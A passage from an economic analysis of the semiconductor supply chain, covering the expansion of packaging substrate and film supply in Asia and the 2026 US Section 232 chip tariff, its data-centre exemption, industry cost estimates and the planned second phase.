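Most of the new money is going into expanding established substrate companies. Ibiden already has more than 70 percent of the market for high-end substrates, according to an industry estimate from the Korean press cited by Wallstreetcn. In October 2026 it added ¥151 billion of investment for AI servers and processors, including capacity for Intel from 2029 (Chiang, *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029*, 2026). A month later it announced another ¥171.5 billion for graphics processors (Dow Jones, *Ibiden Plans $1.07 Billion Investment to Boost GPU Packaging Materials Capacity*, 2026).

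Samsung Electro-Mechanics is the best candidate for a new second source. Wallstreetcn describes it as a new member of Nvidia's supply network, although it had made substrates for other customers for years. It plans to invest about $5 billion in South Korea and Vietnam, according to Evertiq's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics to invest $5 billion to meet FCBGA demand* (2026). A chip designer that can buy from Ibiden, Unimicron, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics is less vulnerable to a fire at any one of them. Small chip designers may benefit less, because much of the new capacity is reserved for the companies that paid for it.

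None of this gives buyers a second source of film or cloth. If anything, more substrate plants will compete for the same limited supply. Nittobo announced a collaboration with Taiwan's Nan Ya Plastics in November 2025, according to Daiwa Investor Relations. Nan Ya could add another production site, but customers would still depend on Nittobo if Nan Ya used its technology or sold through it.

Kojima reports that competitors have begun to enter the market and that work on alternative materials is speeding up. This is the most encouraging sign for buyers, and three years may be too short to build a furnace, improve the yarn and pass every customer's tests. But customers were short of cloth, the market was growing quickly and the incumbent was earning high margins, which gave competitors better conditions than a tariff could. If Nittobo still has over 90 percent of the market, a 25 percent tariff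 would have been unlikely to produce a rival any sooner.

### Ajinomoto's reported cut to China

In August 2026 Ajinomoto reportedly told customers in mainland China that it would cut their supply of ABF by 30 percent. James describes this as something customers had heard, so it should count as unconfirmed.

The motive is also unclear. The news followed China's restrictions on rare-earth exports, which had hit Japan especially hard, so it could be read as retaliation. Ajinomoto may instead have been short of film and chosen to protect its larger customers elsewhere. A government would normally restrict exports through a licensing rule, as Japan did for Korea in 2019, and a cut by the company alone would be easier to reverse.

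China would struggle to replace the missing film. James puts its self-sufficiency below 5 percent and describes domestic producers as racing to qualify their substitutes. If Chinese companies supplied 5 percent of the country's film and Ajinomoto supplied the rest, a 30 percent cut in Ajinomoto's supply would remove 28.5 percent of the total. Chinese producers would have to increase their output almost sevenfold to replace it.

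The cut could help Chinese film producers more than a subsidy would, because it gives Chinese substrate makers a reason to interrupt production and test the producers' film. Soulbrain got a similar chance in South Korea with hydrogen fluoride, though packaging film, like photoresist, is probably harder to copy. Chinese customers would still receive 70 percent of their usual supply, so they might save the Japanese film for their most valuable chips and try the Chinese film on simpler ones.

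## The American chip tariff of 2026 and its data-centre exemption

While chip buyers were prepaying for substrate plants in Asia, the US government was using a tariff to try to move chip production to the United States. Since January 2026 it has charged 25 percent on certain advanced AI chips, but it exempts chips for large American data centres. Importers brought in about $143 billion of computer processing units in the first half of the year and paid the duty on hardly any of them.

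### The security finding

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department has to investigate first, but it does not have to show that imports have harmed an American industry, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains. The trade commission had to decide whether there was such harm before it could approve the laptop screen duties of 1991.

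Commerce opened its investigation on 1 April 2025. The investigation covered chips, bare wafers, substrates, chipmaking machines and their components, and products that contain chips, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Initiates Section 232 National Security Investigation* (2025). The department sent its report to President Trump in December. It did not release the report at the time, although the law requires a public version, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. Outsiders therefore had to rely on the president's summary.

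*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the White House proclamation of 14 January, reports that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. The Commerce Department also found that the country cannot make enough advanced lithography and etching tools. Trump called the dependence on foreign suppliers "a significant economic and national security risk", but he put a tariff on only a very small part of what they supply.

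### Two chips on their way to China

The duty applies to a processor, or a machine containing one, only if the processor falls into one of two performance bands. Commerce measures performance with a score called total processing performance (TPP), which Perkins Coie's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232* defines, in effect, as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times (\text{trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second}) \times (\text{bits per number})$$

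Nvidia's H200 can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840.

| TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Likely target |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

White & Case infer the two targets from the bands and from a new export rule that Commerce issued at the same time. Under that rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must test such a chip before its seller can export it to China. A chip made abroad therefore incurs the 25 percent duty when it enters the United States for testing. Trump had already said the government would take 25 percent of these sales.

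Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later export, but the proclamation rules out refunds. The tariff therefore works mainly as a charge on sales to China. It gives companies little reason to build chip plants in America, because American customers can still import chips without paying the tariff.

The proclamation also exempts chips within the bands that stay in the country if they are for one of seven uses: data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can add others. According to Perkins Coie, a data centre qualifies if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, and a startup must have annual revenue below $1 billion.

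Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, credits the data-centre exemption for the fact that importers paid almost none of the tariff on $143.2 billion of processing units in the first half of 2026. But the tariff covers only chips whose performance scores fall within two bands, and that limit probably spared at least as much of this trade as the exemption did. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, far above both bands, so its importers would owe nothing even without the exemption. A 25 percent tariff on all $143.2 billion would have come to about $36 billion in six months, more than all the construction grants that the Commerce Department had promised under the CHIPS Act by July 2025.

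### Why the government spared data centres

A tariff moves orders to domestic suppliers only if those suppliers exist. *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), published by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, reports that the United States imports more than 95 percent of its servers. It also cites Taiwan's economics ministry, which says that Taiwan makes all the AI servers sold under American brands.

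Unlike a tariff on packaging film, which accelerator buyers would not notice, a tariff on accelerators would substantially raise the cost of a data centre. Chips account for about 54% of data-centre spending, according to CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a study that CCIA paid for. With no American replacement, buyers would have to pay the duty or build fewer data centres. The Trump administration wanted both more data centres and fewer chip imports, and for now it has put data centres first by exempting their chips from the tariff.

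The Trump administration made a similar choice in April 2026, when it changed its tariffs on steel, aluminium and copper products and explicitly left out accelerator boards and server racks. On the day of the chip proclamation, Trump also declared imports of processed minerals a security threat, but he imposed no tariff and told officials to negotiate with other countries, partly about price floors. Negotiating price floors was a better approach than a tariff for refined metals, because the main danger to a new producer is a sudden price collapse.

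The exemption could still be part of a sensible plan. AI companies could import chips tariff-free while American chip plants are under construction, then pay the tariff once those plants can supply them. CSIS recommends something close to this, with a five-year exemption and tariffs that rise as American plants reach set levels of output. But the plan depends on investors believing that the tariff will eventually arrive, and they have less reason to believe it each time the government exempts data centres because they are too important to tax.

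### What a tariff on data centres might cost

CCIA estimated in June 2026 that ending the exemption would cost the United States $90 billion a year. The calculation starts with three numbers. Computing equipment makes up 78 percent of data-centre spending, about 80 percent of it is imported, and the duty is 25 percent:

$$0.78 \times 0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.156$$

Building a data centre would therefore cost 15.6 percent more. CCIA then assumed that companies would cancel, delay or move abroad some of their investment: 10 percent for the large cloud companies, which pay from their own cash, 40 percent for developers that borrow heavily, and 20 percent for everyone else. The weighted average is 20 percent, or $450 billion of the $2.25 trillion that CCIA expected companies to spend from 2026 to 2030. CCIA also calculated the effect of milder tariffs.

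| Tariff | Added cost of a data centre | Estimated loss per year | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on chips and servers | 15.6% | $90 billion | 243,000 |
| 10% on chips and servers | 6.2% | $45 billion | 122,000 |
| 25%, servers exempt | 4.7% | $36 billion | 98,000 |
| 10%, servers exempt | 1.9% | $16 billion | 43,000 |

The 15.6 percent figure is reasonable if importers pass on the whole duty. Nvidia earns a gross margin of around 75 percent and could absorb some of the duty, but it has little reason to while customers elsewhere are short of chips.

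The investment loss is much less certain, because the cancellation rates are judgements. If indebted developers cancelled 20 percent of their plans instead of 40, the loss would fall to $63 billion a year. CCIA also counts each dollar of lost investment as roughly a dollar of lost GDP, partly by including the profit that American chip designers make on chips from Taiwan. But Nvidia would still earn that profit if a data centre moved to Canada. Leaving it out while keeping CCIA's other assumptions would cut the estimate to about $58 billion. The duty would also go to the US Treasury, which could spend it on something else.

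In October, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) doubled the estimate to about $180 billion a year. The increase came mostly from a higher forecast of data-centre spending, so it adds little evidence about how companies would respond. CCIA has an interest in a large number because it wants the government to keep the exemption and extend it to smaller data centres. It had already lobbied against broad chip tariffs with TechNet in their *Letter on Semiconductor Tariffs* (2025).

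The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published two estimates of how much GDP the US would lose over ten years under a 25 percent tariff on all imported chips. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* estimated $1.6 trillion, while an article from earlier the same month, *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026), estimated $4.4 trillion. Both put the ten-year loss per person at just under $5,000, which for about 340 million Americans is roughly $1.6 trillion, so the larger total looks like a mistake.

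A broad tariff would be expensive according to all of these estimates, but their size depends heavily on assumptions, and none includes the value of being less dependent on Taiwan.

### The second phase

The January proclamation describes a second phase, after trade negotiations, in which the president may impose "significant" tariffs on chips, chipmaking machines and products that contain chips. Companies that invest in American chip production, or in "certain parts" of the supply chain, would pay less under what the White House calls a tariff offset programme.

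Commerce was supposed to report on the data-centre chip market by 1 July 2026, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. It had published nothing by 27 August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). In late October CCIA still described the exemption as under review.

Officials have continued to threaten broader chip tariffs. In late August the news site Politico reported a plan to tax laptops, game consoles and data-centre servers in stages. The Thai news agency Infoquest reported that the plan was at an early stage and could change a lot, and that the White House had told Politico its policies had already attracted hundreds of billions of dollars of chip investment. Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* that the January exemption might not survive.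 Law360 reported in *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said a broad tariff is coming but that companies committing to American manufacturing would be exempt.

The tariff's effect depends heavily on which products it covers. CSIS estimates that about 80 percent of the chips the United States imports arrive inside other goods. A tariff on loose chips alone would miss most of them and encourage companies to assemble servers abroad, much as the 1991 duty on screens encouraged them to assemble laptops abroad. Taxing servers and exempting loose chips would encourage assembly in the United States, but companies would need several years to expand it, and the chips would still come from Taiwan.

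In November the government proposed new tariffs and again left chips out. On 25 November the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, found that 14 economies had built more factories than demand justified (USTR, 2026). Greer acted under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. Tariffs on goods from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union would be at most 15 percent, and none would take effect before a hearing on 25 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap* (2026).

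The notice exempts chips and other goods that Section 232 tariffs already cover, as well as IT devices and critical minerals, according to 안 (2026) in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times. It exempts only some chemicals, so photoresist, for example, could face the 15 percent rate if it is not on the exemption list.

Lee (2026) reported in *Korea challenges US claims of state-led manufacturing overcapacity* that Greer's office nevertheless cited a planned South Korean chip cluster as an example of excess capacity. That complaint is odd during a chip shortage. Lee Jong-hwan, a chip engineering professor at Sangmyung University, thinks Washington really wants more of the plants in the United States.

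### Did the threat bring investment?

Supporters of the tariff can argue that it was meant to get companies to invest, and that the threat of a duty can do this even if no one pays it. Perkins Coie notes that South Korea, Taiwan and Japan have all made agreements that may lower their exposure to chip tariffs in return for large investments in the United States. TSMC's extra $100 billion of American investment also came while tariffs were being threatened. Lee Jong-hwan advises Seoul to keep its domestic projects but be flexible about adding production lines in the United States, which suggests that the pressure is having some effect.

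Companies announced much of the investment before the threat, though. They had announced $540 billion of American chip and electronics projects between 2022 and May 2025, according to ITIF's *Short-Circuited* (2025). CSIS later cited an industry total of $630 billion. If the two totals cover roughly the same kinds of investment, companies had announced 86 percent of the larger total within two months of the investigation's start.

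That comparison is a little unfair to the tariff, because Trump had threatened chip tariffs before the investigation. If the $540 billion includes TSMC's extra $100 billion, up to $190 billion of the total, or 30 percent, may have followed the threats. The industry total may also omit promises in the trade agreements that companies have not yet turned into specific projects. But AI demand was rising throughout, and TSMC cited it as the reason for speeding up its second Arizona plant. CSIS credits the CHIPS Act with more than half a trillion dollars of investment, so the White House and supporters of the Act are probably claiming some of the same projects.

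Neither total separates plants under construction from those only planned. The large projects already under way, such as TSMC's first plants in Phoenix, Amkor's packaging plant and SK Hynix's memory-packaging plant in Indiana, were all planned before 2025, although TSMC and Amkor have since enlarged theirs. An American chip plant takes more than three years on average to go from permitting to first production, so a company that applied for permits the day the investigation opened would probably not make a chip before the middle of 2028.

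No pledge linked to the tariff appears to include a factory for complete lithography machines, packaging film, T-glass or EUV resist. While the industry faced the threat of the tariff, Nittobo, Ibiden, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo kept expanding in Asia, close to their main customers.

The offset programme could in principle change that. A company that imports $1 billion of servers would owe $250 million at 25 percent, more than the $200 million cost of the hypothetical film plant. If paying for such a plant earned a full exemption, the importer would recover its money within a year and have a reason to help test the film. But the plans tie relief to chipmaking investment, according to Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*, so a company would have no reason to choose a film plant over the chip plant it already wanted to build.

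Generous relief would also weaken the tariff. CSIS find that a tariff exempting every company that commits to American manufacturing would add very little to data-centre costs, because Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC have all made such commitments. If a commitment is enough to qualify, a company could promise a plant, import duty-free for years and cancel the plant when demand falls. Commerce could reduce this risk by granting relief only as plants reach production, as it did with most CHIPS Act grants.

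### A tax on building American chip plants

The second phase could also cover chipmaking machines, which would add to the cost of American plants. According to CSIS, a plant for older logic chips already costs 10 percent more to build and 35 percent more to run in the United States than in Taiwan, even after existing subsidies.

If a company built a $20 billion chip plant and spent half the money on imported machines (an invented share), a 25 percent duty would add $2.5 billion, or 12.5 percent of the project's cost. The median CHIPS Act grant covered 14.2 percent of a project's cost, so the tariff would offset most of a grant that size. The company could not avoid the duty on its EUV machines by buying American ones, because no one makes them in the United States. A competitor in Taiwan would buy the same machines without paying the duty.

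Taxing the machines and materials while exempting finished chips would be the worst combination. If an American plant makes a $1,000 chip with $200 of imported machines and materials, a 25 percent duty on those inputs costs it $50, or 6.25 percent of the $800 left for wages, other costs and profit. The Taiwanese plant pays no duty on its inputs and, under the data-centre exemption, none on its chips. Economists call this negative effective protection, because the tariffs as a whole favour the foreign producer. Adding a 25 percent duty on finished chips would reverse the result but raise the cost of data centres. The government could instead exempt machines for American plants, and the offset programme might do so.

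Accelerator wafers from Phoenix still go to Taiwan for packaging, so a broad tariff without a special rule would tax TSMC's American-made processors at the same 25 percent rate as its Taiwanese ones.
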